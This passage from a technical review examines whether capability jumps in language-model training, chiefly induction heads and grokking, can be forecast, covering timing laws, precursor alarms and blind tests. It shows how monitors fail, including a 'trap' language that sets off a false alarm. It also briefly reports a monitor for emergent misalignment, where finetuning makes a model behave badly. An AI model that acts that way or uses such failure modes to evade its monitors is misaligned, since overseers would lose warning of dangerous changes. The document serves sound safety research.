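The rate $\lambda$ shows that $T$ belongs outside the square root. Some text copies of the paper put it inside, which would make the plateau grow far too slowly with sequence length.

The linear equations get the scale right but overstate the wait, because they hold only while $\Delta a$ is small. On the plateau $\alpha$ is close to $e^{\Delta a}/T$, so attention speeds up its own growth. If that factor stays in and only the small terms go, the equations become $\dot w = \lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $\dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w e^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$, and $w$ takes off at

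$$t = T\sqrt d\int_0^\infty e^{-u^2/2}\,du = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;T\sqrt d \approx 1.25\,T\sqrt d .$$

The result no longer contains a logarithm, and for $T=4{,}096$ and $d=64$ it comes to about 41,000 units of time, whereas the linear formula gives 178,000 for a loss that has fallen by four fifths. The simulations agree with the shorter time. Zucchet and colleagues summarised them with the power law $1.51\,T^{0.99}R^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$, where $R$ is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence. For the same $T$ and $d$, with $R=1$, the power law gives 43,700.

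If the relevant token appears $R$ times in a sequence, an untrained head gives it $R$ times as much attention, which shortens the plateau. Repetition across sequences also shortens it. Suppose each sequence has probability $p$ of using the same special token as its relevant token. The theory then predicts that the plateau will be shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, which is about 4 when $d=64$ and $p$ is one half. The network quickly learns the right output for that token, which sharpens its attention and so speeds up learning for all the others.

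### The same task in a transformer

The team then trained ordinary small transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token could be anywhere and an extra number marked it. Most of these runs used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and that most language-model developers use in some form. The plateau again followed a power law. The exponents below show how strongly its length depended on each property of the data:

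| Network and optimiser | Sequence length $T$ | Dimension $d$ | Repeats $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.99 |
| One layer, one head, stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 | not fitted |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | not fitted |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | −0.80 |

The theory correctly predicted the direction of every effect, but not the sizes. Longer sequences and larger dimensions lengthened the plateau in every network, and repetition shortened it. In the toy model, doubling the sequence length multiplies the plateau's length by 2.0, and doubling the dimension multiplies it by 1.4. In the two-layer transformer the factors are 1.7 and 2.4, so dimension matters more. If that transformer's dimension were 16 times larger, the toy model's exponents would predict a plateau 4 times as long, but it would be 36 times as long.

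Much of the discrepancy comes from details that the toy model leaves out. Adam was up to almost 100 times faster than stochastic gradient descent on the hardest versions of the task, and it roughly halved the exponent for sequence length. Fixing the relevant token's position halved that exponent again, to 0.29. Extra layers and heads hardly changed the exponents. So the optimiser and the details of the task matter more here than the size of the network, and neither is easy to include in a solvable model.

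### Two patterns at once

Induction needs two heads, each with its own sparse pattern. To see whether the theory extended to it, Zucchet's team used associative recall. The prompt lists pairs of tokens, say K–7, M–2 and P–5, and then gives M as the query, for which the answer is 2. A four-layer transformer trained with Adam went through one jump, and attention in the two relevant layers sharpened at the same time. The number of steps before it reached 5 percent accuracy was

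$$0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times as long. Repeating the queried pair within the prompt brought the jump forward by a factor of up to four. With too much repetition, though, the network learned shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent value, that failed on ordinary prompts.

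The team guessed that the exponent is high because the two sparse patterns have to form together and each adds about 1. A separate derivation supports this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer on nearly the same task. It proves that if all the weights start at zero, only 19 combinations of them ever change. In experiments, just three of the 19 formed the induction head, and these match the three parameters of Reddy's model. When only those three are trained, the time until the head forms grows as the square of the number of pairs, $N^2$.

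The square arises because untrained attention dilutes the signal twice. An untrained attention layer returns an average over the whole prompt, in which the right label has a share of about $1/N$. The output layer learns from this diluted signal first, in a time proportional to $N$. The second attention layer must then match the query against information from the first attention layer, which is still untrained and dilutes that information by another factor of $N$, so the second layer's gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$. The first layer sharpens last, as in Reddy's model.

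The derived exponent of 2 is close to the measured 2.25, and the two probably share a cause. But the proof assumes gradient flow, perfectly distinct inputs and a query that always refers to the last pair, while the experiment used Adam. Some of the closeness may be luck, since switching to Adam changed the exponents a lot in the simpler task. The theorem also omits the constant in front of $N^2$, which is needed to predict the step at which the jump will come.

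### A rule fitted to language models

None of these tasks involves ordinary text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) instead trained many small language models on web text and looked in the results for a rule that predicts when induction heads emerge. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences in each weight update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence).

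To find the onset, they ran each checkpoint on a string of 50 random tokens repeated twice in a row. For every attention head, they measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first, and they kept the highest score. This score stays flat early in training, rises steeply, then flattens again. They fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the point where the first two meet as the onset, so the onset marks the start of the rise. Copying accuracy improves slightly later.

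Across 35 models, the best fit was

$$N_{\text{onset}} = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $N_{\text{onset}}$ is the number of training tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was .986. The number of parameters made no detectable difference, from 50 million to 7 billion. When the team fitted the rule to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance. Training six of the configurations with three seeds each showed that the onset typically varied by 2 to 16 percent from one seed to another.

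The formula is a linear regression on logarithms with no derivation, and its exponents are less certain than two decimal places suggest. When the team refitted it to the six configurations run with several seeds, the exponent for batch size was about 0.53 instead of 0.63.

Dividing by $BC$, the number of tokens in an update, gives the onset in updates: $e^{13.26}/(B^{0.37}C^{0.62})$. Doubling the batch therefore makes induction appear after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. Doubling the context makes it appear after 35 percent fewer updates but 30 percent more tokens.

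Measured in updates, a longer context makes induction emerge sooner here but later in associative recall. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the contradiction to three effects of a longer context. It gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated phrases to learn from, but makes the right token harder to find. In ordinary text the first two effects seem to outweigh the third, whereas associative recall isolates the third. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a solvable model can give the correct direction of an effect for its own task but the wrong direction for a language model.

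Repetition in the data also had different effects. It shortened the plateau for Zucchet's team, but in the web-text experiments, changing the share of passages with repeated word pairs changed how steeply the score rose, with no significant effect on when the rise began. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) likewise found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, not clustered before the jump. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples in the critical window. Both results suggest that the timing depends on accumulated training rather than on a special batch of data.

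Repetition does determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama's team trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. When half of all tokens were repeats, an induction head formed only if the same token followed at least about one time in five. With much less repetition than this, no induction head formed, but the timing formula would still have predicted when one would form.

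### Checking the rule on public models

Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. The rule gives

$$e^{13.26}\times 1024^{0.63}\times 2048^{0.38} \approx 0.82\text{ billion tokens},$$

or about update 390. Howe tested five Pythia models and found the same window in all of them. At 1.07 billion tokens, seeing a random sequence before lowered the loss on it by only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion, it lowered the loss by 9.7 nats. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) dates the formation of the circuit in two of these models to between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

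*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives a figure of 6 billion tokens for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. That is compatible with this, because the paper's main survey had no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. A side test at 2.1 billion found a head whose attention to the right token was already 125 times the baseline, above the paper's threshold of 50.

So the prediction is early by at least 30 percent and at most a factor of 2.6. That is respectable for a rule with two inputs, but it isn't an independent test, because six Pythia models were among the 35 in the fit. The four largest are also the only models in the fit with more than 350 million parameters. All six have the same batch and context size, and their checkpoints around the jump are a factor of two apart, so an effect of model size smaller than that would not have shown up.

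OLMo, an open model family not used to fit the rule, is a harder test. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 trained on batches of 512 sequences, or about 2 million tokens per batch, which makes each sequence about 4,096 tokens long. The rule puts the onset at 0.7 billion tokens. Howe found no copying ability at 1 billion tokens but did find it at the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion. For the first OLMo generation, the rule predicts onset at roughly 1 billion tokens. At 8 billion, Howe measured a gain from repetition of 0.7 nats, below the 2-nat threshold for success. Either induction started several times later than predicted, or it started on time and grew slowly. The rule can't address the second possibility because it predicts only when induction starts.

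More tests of this kind will be difficult with public models, because few have checkpoints early enough. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 has none between step 0 and step 1,000, TinyLlama's first is at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart.

### When induction would form in a frontier run

Developers rarely publish the settings of their largest runs, so the calculation needs assumed ones. Take batches of 2,048 sequences with 8,192 tokens each, and a run of 15 trillion tokens. Each update then uses 16.8 million tokens, and the run has about 894,000 updates. The rule gives

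$$e^{13.26}\times 2048^{0.63}\times 8192^{0.38} \approx 2.1\text{ billion tokens}.$$

This is near update 128, about 0.014 percent of the way through the run.

The number is an extrapolation, because the models in the fit used from about 500 tokens to 2 million tokens per update, and the assumed run uses eight times the largest of these. There are good reasons to think the true onset would be later.

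The benefit of larger updates was already shrinking within the fitted range. At a context of 1,024 tokens, going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch should have cut the number of updates by a factor of 1.67, but the measured factor was 1.19. At a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context should have cut it by a factor of 1.54, but the measured factor was 1.12. Aoyama's team suspects that at large context sizes, the difficulty of retrieval becomes the main constraint and delays induction. If so, the rule applies only at context sizes too small for this to happen.

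The learning rate is another. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run. In Aoyama's experiments, this warm-up took 1 percent of training and ended before the onset. If a frontier run raised the learning rate linearly over 2,000 updates, the rate at update 128 would be about 6 percent of its maximum, and the weights would hardly have changed.

The team's regressions also contradict each other at this scale. Besides the rule for attention scores, they fitted one for when copying accuracy starts to improve, which always came later in their experiments. For the assumed frontier run, however, the accuracy rule gives about update 100 and the unrounded attention rule about update 135, so the copying behaviour would appear before the head that produces it.

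The rough answer is still that induction would almost certainly form within the first percent of the run. The first OLMo generation needed between 2,000 and 3,000 updates to pass Howe's threshold, and even 3,000 updates of the assumed frontier run would amount to 50 billion tokens, a third of 1 percent of the total. Sceptics cite this early formation as one reason to doubt that induction is relevant to later capabilities.

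### What a developer must know beforehand

A developer knows the batch and context sizes before training starts, which makes the fitted rule easy to use. The other inputs are harder to come by:

| Timing law | Properties of the planned run | What earlier runs must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues, sparse attention | length of the sequence, dimension of the task, repetition of the relevant token | the constant and the exponents for the actual optimiser and architecture |
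| Muşat and colleagues, induction in a simplified transformer | number of pairs in the context | the constant |
| Aoyama and colleagues, induction in language models | batch size and context size | the constant and both exponents |

Even the first column of inputs to the derived laws is hard to determine outside the laboratory. In the toy task, $T$ and $d$ are plain numbers, but with a corpus of web pages and code, a developer would have to decide which tokens a given skill depends on, how many others compete with them, and how complicated the mapping from token to answer is. The fitted rule avoids these questions because it covers a single capability that researchers have already watched form in dozens of models.

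The fitted rule also leaves out the learning rate, which Aoyama's team kept the same in all the models they trained. In Howe's small transformers, halving the learning rate more than doubled the interval between the formation of the previous-token head and the start of copying. The derived laws include the learning rate when they convert time into training steps, but that conversion fails for the Adam optimizer.

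Even when every input is known, each law gives the same onset time for all runs with the same settings. In these small models, changing the random seed shifted the onset by several percent, so a forecaster needs measurements from the run itself to tell one run from another.

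## Has a jump been forecast inside a run before it happened?

Jumps have been forecast inside a run before they happened, for induction in small transformers. In July 2026 Howe published a rule that gives each run its own forecast, and tested it on runs that started after the rule was fixed. Almost all the other evidence comes from searching the records of finished runs. It is still useful here because it shows what changes while the loss is flat.

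### Attention that sharpens during the plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer linear-attention transformer to read sixteen numbers and output the first, then the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. To get a sum right, the network has to attend to the two numbers being added, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the right positions. Between about steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely moved. Over the whole run, the share climbed from near 0 to about 0.8, much more gradually than accuracy did.

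Slow attention also held the network back. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten made the network learn sooner, and cutting it to a half or a fifth made it learn later. When Gopalani and Hu gave a new network the finished embeddings and attention weights and trained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the other finished layers instead did not help. In the two-weight example, by contrast, setting either weight to its final size would end the plateau.

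The measure depends on knowing the right positions. For sums, anyone could write them down before training, but Gopalani and Hu used them to explain plateaus and made no forecast.

They also found two signs that can be measured without knowing the solution. During the plateau, the network kept repeating the same output token, and its internal vectors for different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both signs faded as attention improved. The vectors also became parallel in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, within the first few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This similarity seems to be a feature of the very beginning of pretraining, so it probably can't be used to predict later jumps.

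### Working parts with no visible effect

A network can also compute useful intermediate results before it can use them. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and graph search, in 18,544 runs. On six of the problems, the lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute stayed nearly flat over a wide range of compute, then fell steeply. Individual runs showed the same pattern.

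Naidu and colleagues looked for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry bits in addition. For each value, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the value from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input). Probes could predict several of these values before the loss began to fall. The team calls these values quiet features.

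To test whether trained networks needed these features, they removed each one from the activations and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random direction. Removing the carry lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points on 16-bit addition and 75 points on 64-bit addition. Removing the next bit of the first number, which a probe could also read, had no effect on 16-bit addition but lowered accuracy by 93 points on 32-bit addition. A probe can therefore find information that the network isn't using, and a monitor built on such a probe would give false alarms.

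A developer could in principle prepare these probes before a run, since the candidate features came from textbooks and not from the finished network. But the team marked the start of the drop after seeing the whole loss curve, and had no rule for predicting when the drop would happen once a probe could read the carry bit. They suggest using probes for early warning but did not try it.

### Jumps hidden in the total loss

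Both of those studies started from a known task. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to discover which skills a network learns suddenly without naming them beforehand. Their method, POLCA, divides the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it splits each example's change in loss among many directions in which the weights can move. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the contribution between two checkpoints is roughly

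$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big),$$

the slope of that example's loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along $b$. (The full method adds a small correction for curvature.) Examples whose contributions change at the same time probably depend on the same skill, so POLCA groups them.

The team tested this on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens but didn't isolate carrying. In the best group, 51 percent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in POLCA's best group. On a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that the team kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

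About 36 percent of the POLCA groups in the addition experiment changed fastest after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This is limited evidence that the changes were abrupt, because even a gentle curve has a point where it accelerates most. The ordinary loss on the same examples often stayed smooth, so a sharp change along one direction in the weights does not by itself show a capability jump.

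POLCA needs a finished run, because it builds its directions from checkpoints spread over the whole run, discards directions along which the average loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, and then groups complete curves. It could still help with forecasting by identifying skills in a small finished run that are worth watching in a larger one.

### Thirty runs that differ only in the seed

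Howe's main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds. Aoyama and colleagues' batch-and-context rule would predict the same onset for all of them.

The networks learned an artificial language in which the current token alone determines the odds for the next one, except that some passages occur twice. The distance between the copies varied, so a network could not succeed by always looking back a fixed number of positions. Howe counted the jump as complete when, at two consecutive checks, a network's loss on a random sequence was at least 2 nats lower if it had seen the sequence before. The networks reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

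The alarm relied on the previous-token head, the first of the two parts of the induction circuit. It went off when a head in the first layer gave at least 10 percent of its attention, on average, to the preceding token. In all 30 runs, it went off 825 to 1,125 steps before the jump. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the training up to the jump.

The alarms also came in almost the same order as the jumps. Howe found a rank correlation of 0.977 (95 percent confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 means the two orders match exactly and about 0 means they are unrelated.

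A much simpler alarm, a threshold on the training loss, ranked the runs just as well. Howe picked the best possible threshold after seeing the results, and the time each run crossed it also had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time of the jump. But the threshold was detecting jumps that had already begun. The median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the jump.

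Howe had planned to compare the two methods by rank correlation alone, and by that standard the precursor had no advantage. Howe concluded that researchers have to judge a forecast by ranking and lead time together. A developer has no time to act on a forecast with high correlation but no lead, and doesn't know how long to wait after an early alarm that is unrelated to the time of the jump. Another candidate, the slight improvement in copying before the jump, failed on ranking, with a correlation of −0.03 with the jump's timing.

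Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with a stated certainty by using split-conformal calibration, which measures the forecast errors on some runs to set the margin for others. Using 15 runs for calibration, Howe forecast that the jump would come 975 steps after the alarm, with a margin of about 150 steps on either side. With so few runs and a target of 90 percent, the standard procedure sets the margin to the largest error seen in calibration. All 15 of the remaining jumps fell inside their windows, which were about 300 steps wide, much narrower than the 1,750 steps over which the jumps were spread.

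### New settings and blocked runs

Those 15 runs had the same settings as the calibration runs, and Howe did not treat them as a blind test. For the blind tests, Howe committed the whole rule to a public code repository, then trained new networks and scored them once. No outside body held the record, but the time stamps are public.

| Test | What changed | Forecast window | Jumps inside it | Lowest true rate compatible with this |
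|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | the seed only | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Blind test B | a wider network and less repetition in the data | the same | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Blind test C | a newly generated language | the same | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| Blind test of the ratio | the learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The last column gives the one-sided 95 percent limit for each row. Across the tests, the forecasts were usually right, but no row comes close to proving that a 90 percent window is right 90 percent of the time. In tests B and C, the alarm came before the jump in every run, with rank correlations of 0.988 and 0.952.

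Every run in the table ends in a jump, so Howe tested for false alarms separately by training blocked runs, which were altered so that induction could not form. The main experiment had 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, so there was nothing to copy, and five trained a single-layer model, which cannot hold the two-part circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15.

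Howe had expected it to go off in the ten runs without repetition, but attention to the previous token never passed 6 percent. In this language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token helps the network only when passages repeat.

### A language that sets off the alarm

That result suggested a way to defeat the alarm. Howe built a "trap" language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even without induction. The language needed some tuning. One early version was too hard to learn, so the head was not useful, and another was so rich that induction did not appear within the training budget.

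In the final version, the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The previous-token head had formed, but induction, the capability it was supposed to predict, could not develop. Ordinary text is probably closer to the trap language than to the original one, since in most languages the previous word helps to predict the next. On this evidence, a developer who watched only the previous-token head would get an alarm whether or not induction was coming.

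Howe's solution was to require both the previous-token head and a small early gain in copying at the same check. The gain alone also gave brief false alarms, in 2 of 10 runs. The combination gave none in the ten blocked runs, and in ten normal runs it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had settled on this combination before training the networks.

The repaired alarm gives a somewhat different kind of warning, though. In the trap language the head forms early for other reasons, so the copying gain probably determines when the alarm goes off. By then the model already has a trace of the capability. That is harmless for copying, but the alarm would be less useful to a developer who wanted to act before a dangerous capability appeared at all. The developer would also need a test sensitive enough to detect the trace.

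Across all the experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. With a true false-alarm rate of 9 percent, 33 runs would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty, so rates up to roughly that level remain possible. For the trap language alone, with ten runs, the limit is 26 percent. These figures also assume that future blocked runs would resemble Howe's. The original alarm also had no false alarms until Howe thought of a language that made it fail.

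### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The forecast that the jump would come 975 steps after the alarm held for a wider network and a new language, but it failed when Howe changed how fast the networks trained. Halving the learning rate multiplied the interval between alarm and jump by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. An interval of about 2,200 steps would put the jump more than 1,000 steps past the end of the forecast window. The forecast had passed blind tests B and C because their changes happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

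Howe then pooled 80 runs from all the experiments and found a more stable relationship. The alarm typically came 84.3 percent of the way to the jump. The figure was between 82.5 and 86.5 percent in half the runs and between 73.9 and 89.8 percent in all of them, although the slowest jumps took three times as long as the fastest. The jump therefore comes at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 10,000 implies a jump near step 11,900.

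Howe had found the ratio by searching through finished runs, so it needed its own blind test, which is in the last row of the table. The five jumps came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

The new rule is less precise. Its window runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, nearly the full range seen in the 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,400, the old window would be steps 6,225 to 6,525, and the new one is 5,994 to 7,344. The new window is 1,350 steps wide, not much less than the 1,750-step spread among the original 30 runs. The new rule can adjust to a change in learning rate, but for runs with identical settings it only slightly narrows the range of steps in which the jump could come. A developer could get the narrow window back by calibrating on several runs with the exact settings of the planned one, but nobody could afford that at frontier scale.

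### What theory says about the ratio

Howe measured the ratio but doesn't explain its value. Solvable models explain part of the pattern. Under gradient flow, the learning rate only determines how many steps make up one unit of time. Halving it doubles every interval, measured in steps, so the ratio between two events stays the same. Howe's factor of 2.27 is reasonably close to the predicted 2. The argument doesn't extend to batch size, because gradient flow has no batches.

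It also does not produce the ratio of 1.19. Suppose a monitor for the merged linear-attention model raises an alarm when each layer reaches 38 percent of its final size. With initial weights of 0.01, the alarm comes at $2.00\tau$ and the half-way point of the jump at $2.44\tau$, a ratio of 1.22. With initial weights of 0.001, the times are $3.15\tau$ and $3.59\tau$, a ratio of 1.14. In this model, changing the initial weights changes the ratio but not the delay, while changing the learning rate does the opposite. A lower alarm threshold would raise the ratio in both cases. So 1.19 probably reflects Howe's threshold and initialisation as well as something about induction.

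Howe's alarm depends on first-layer attention to the preceding item rising early, which seems to conflict with the solvable models of induction. In Reddy's network, this attention changed only at the jump, and in the model that Muşat and colleagues analysed, the first layer also sharpens last. Howe's result may be compatible with these models, since the alarm's threshold of 10 percent is low and the head could sharpen mostly after crossing it. But a developer who had used the models to choose a precursor would have rejected first-layer attention, even though Howe's alarm worked.

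*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) comes closest to a derivation. It treats the formation of a circuit as a rare event in which all the missing parts have to line up at once, with no reward for getting only some of them right. The expected wait then grows exponentially with the number of missing parts, and the jump comes at a fixed multiple of the time when the precursor formed. The argument assumes that training noise explores the region around the plateau thoroughly before the network escapes, which Dong acknowledges nobody has proved for transformers. The theory doesn't give the value of the multiple, which Dong estimated as 1.24 by fitting it to five Pythia models.

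Dong then fixed that number and applied it to six other models from the Pythia and OLMo families. All six predictions were within 25 percent of the actual time, with a median error of 5 percent. As a control, Dong tried 200 random heads in place of the precursor, and their predictions were no better than guessing. These results are useful support from models that neither researcher trained. The test was easy in one respect, though, because the Pythia models all acquire induction at about the same point. The 5 percent error also depends heavily on how Dong interpolated between checkpoints, because there were so few near the jump. The closeness of 1.24 to 1.19 may be partly luck, since Dong counted a head as formed at a score of 0.5 and Howe's alarm used 0.10.

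### Monitors that failed when the recipe changed

Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. The study covered 466 runs on arithmetic with remainders and handwritten digit recognition. The delay in grokking can last tens of thousands of steps, which gives a monitor plenty of time.

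Initially, a monitor that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, which was 60 percent of the delay, and raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, the median was 18,000 steps.

Howe then tested the monitors on runs with an altered training recipe. Some of the alterations held the size of the weights at a value where unaltered networks never generalise. A monitor that tracked weight size had worked well before, but now gave a median warning of zero steps. The combined monitor also failed, because it avoided false alarms by checking measurements such as weight size, which the new recipe had changed. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms.

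The best repair used knowledge of the mechanism. Howe accepted the plain probe's alarm only when the size of the weights was in a range where earlier experiments had shown that generalisation was possible, and did not fit this range to the new data. The repaired monitor kept 12,400 steps of warning, 53 percent of the delay, under the new recipe. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work on digits, and vice versa. These results are some of the best evidence that theory could help a monitor, since an understanding of why a signal precedes a jump may remain valid when the fitted numbers don't.

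Two other attempts failed completely. In one set of arithmetic runs, networks that had built the right structure but could not generalise gave stronger signals than networks that were about to succeed, and no monitor could keep false alarms to 5 percent. Howe also tried a probe that needed no knowledge of the task and had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mainly Howe's changes to the training.

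In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) proposes a different signal that requires no knowledge of the task. The monitor applies one update from each of two random batches of training data, then returns to the same starting weights and uses the batches in the opposite order. The two results are nearly the same if the loss surface is nearly flat or evenly sloped, but differ if it is strongly curved. Xu raises an alarm when the difference exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

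On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the alarm came before grokking in all 11 runs where Xu could detect both, with a lead of 44 to 97 percent of the time to grokking. On a task about nested brackets, the lead ranged from 17 to 98 percent. In Xu's earlier work on arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the average lead rose from 24 to 95 percent as the learning rate fell. Howe's nearly constant fraction for induction therefore does not hold for this signal.

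Xu's alarm has the opposite weakness to Howe's loss threshold. It comes long before grokking but gives very little information about when grokking will happen. In two runs of the command task with the same learning rate, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On the bracket task, one run had its alarm at step 1,000 and grokked at step 44,000, while another with the same learning rate had its alarm at step 13,500 and grokked at step 29,000.

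Xu reports that lead time follows a power law in the time to grokking, with a very close fit on the command task ($R^2 = 0.99$). Much of that closeness follows from how lead time is defined. It is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and because the alarms all come early, it has to be close to the grokking step. The law also requires the grokking step as an input, which is what a forecaster wants to know. For any grokking step beyond about 39,000, the fitted formula implies an alarm before training begins.

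There is also little evidence on false alarms. Xu counts zero false positives because none of the six control runs grokked, but the false positive rate depends on how many of those runs set off the alarm. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, the signal grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well past the tenfold increase that is part of the threshold.

Grokking also differs from pretraining in ways that matter for forecasts. It usually requires many passes over a small dataset, whereas a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking hold for large-scale pretraining.

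### Larger models and other behaviours

Howe trained every network in the induction study on a single consumer graphics card. To test larger models, Howe applied fixed thresholds to the public checkpoints of seven Pythia and OLMo models with up to about a billion parameters. In all seven, the previous-token head formed before copying began. At the last checkpoint tested before copying began, the previous-token score was already 0.37 in the Pythia models, about ten times the baseline, and 0.22 in OLMo 2. So this order of events is not limited to artificial languages. But each group of settings has only one run, so these results can't show whether an early alarm means an early jump.

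The successful forecasts all concern induction, whose two parts researchers had identified years earlier. Howe sketches a procedure that a laboratory could follow for any capability with a known precursor, but nobody knows a precursor for most of the capabilities that worry developers.

A monitor for a more worrying behaviour has so far usually given no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow data makes a model behave badly in general. The monitor estimates the rate of bad behaviour at each checkpoint and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 6 percent. It raised no alarms in runs where the true rate stayed below 6 percent. In the 24 runs where both the estimate and the true rate crossed 6 percent, the alarm came early in 4, at the same checkpoint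 in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead was zero steps.

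## Do dangerous capabilities arrive in jumps during training?

Narrow skills often arrive in jumps, but the broad abilities that developers class as dangerous probably grow more gradually. The evidence for gradual growth is indirect, because developers have rarely published scores from several checkpoints of the same run.

### What counts as dangerous

Several developers' safety frameworks name in advance the abilities that would make a model too risky without extra safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual ones: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research autonomously. A typical threshold for weapons is that the model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use one.

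Capability thresholds turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, so a new release that crosses one looks like a jump even if the underlying ability has grown steadily. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treats the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

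Dangerous capabilities draw on many skills. To break into a network, a model has to find weaknesses, write working code, keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes. Anthropic's *Sonnet 5 System Card* attributes whatever cyber skill the model has to its general capabilities, not to targeted training. So whether a dangerous capability arrives suddenly depends on whether its component skills do, and on how they combine.

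### Single skills

The clearest evidence on component skills in language models comes from the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, in which the right answer became likely at a training step that depended on the random seed. The experiments tested repetition, continuing a numbered list and picking the right name. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". In one model, much of one head's attention at the final position was on "John" just before the jump, and most of it was on "Mary" at the next checkpoint.

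To test whether such changes caused the jump, the team compared the last checkpoint without a skill and the first checkpoint with it. They ran the same prompt through both, copied one head's attention pattern from the later model into the earlier one, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Then they copied in the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together. The earlier model now showed the skill, and most of the gap between the two checkpoints closed, so the earlier model had lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

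This result supports the theories in which slow attention causes the plateau, but it isn't a forecasting method, because the pasted patterns come from a later checkpoint that a developer wouldn't have yet. The two checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show how long the model's other components had been ready. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result.

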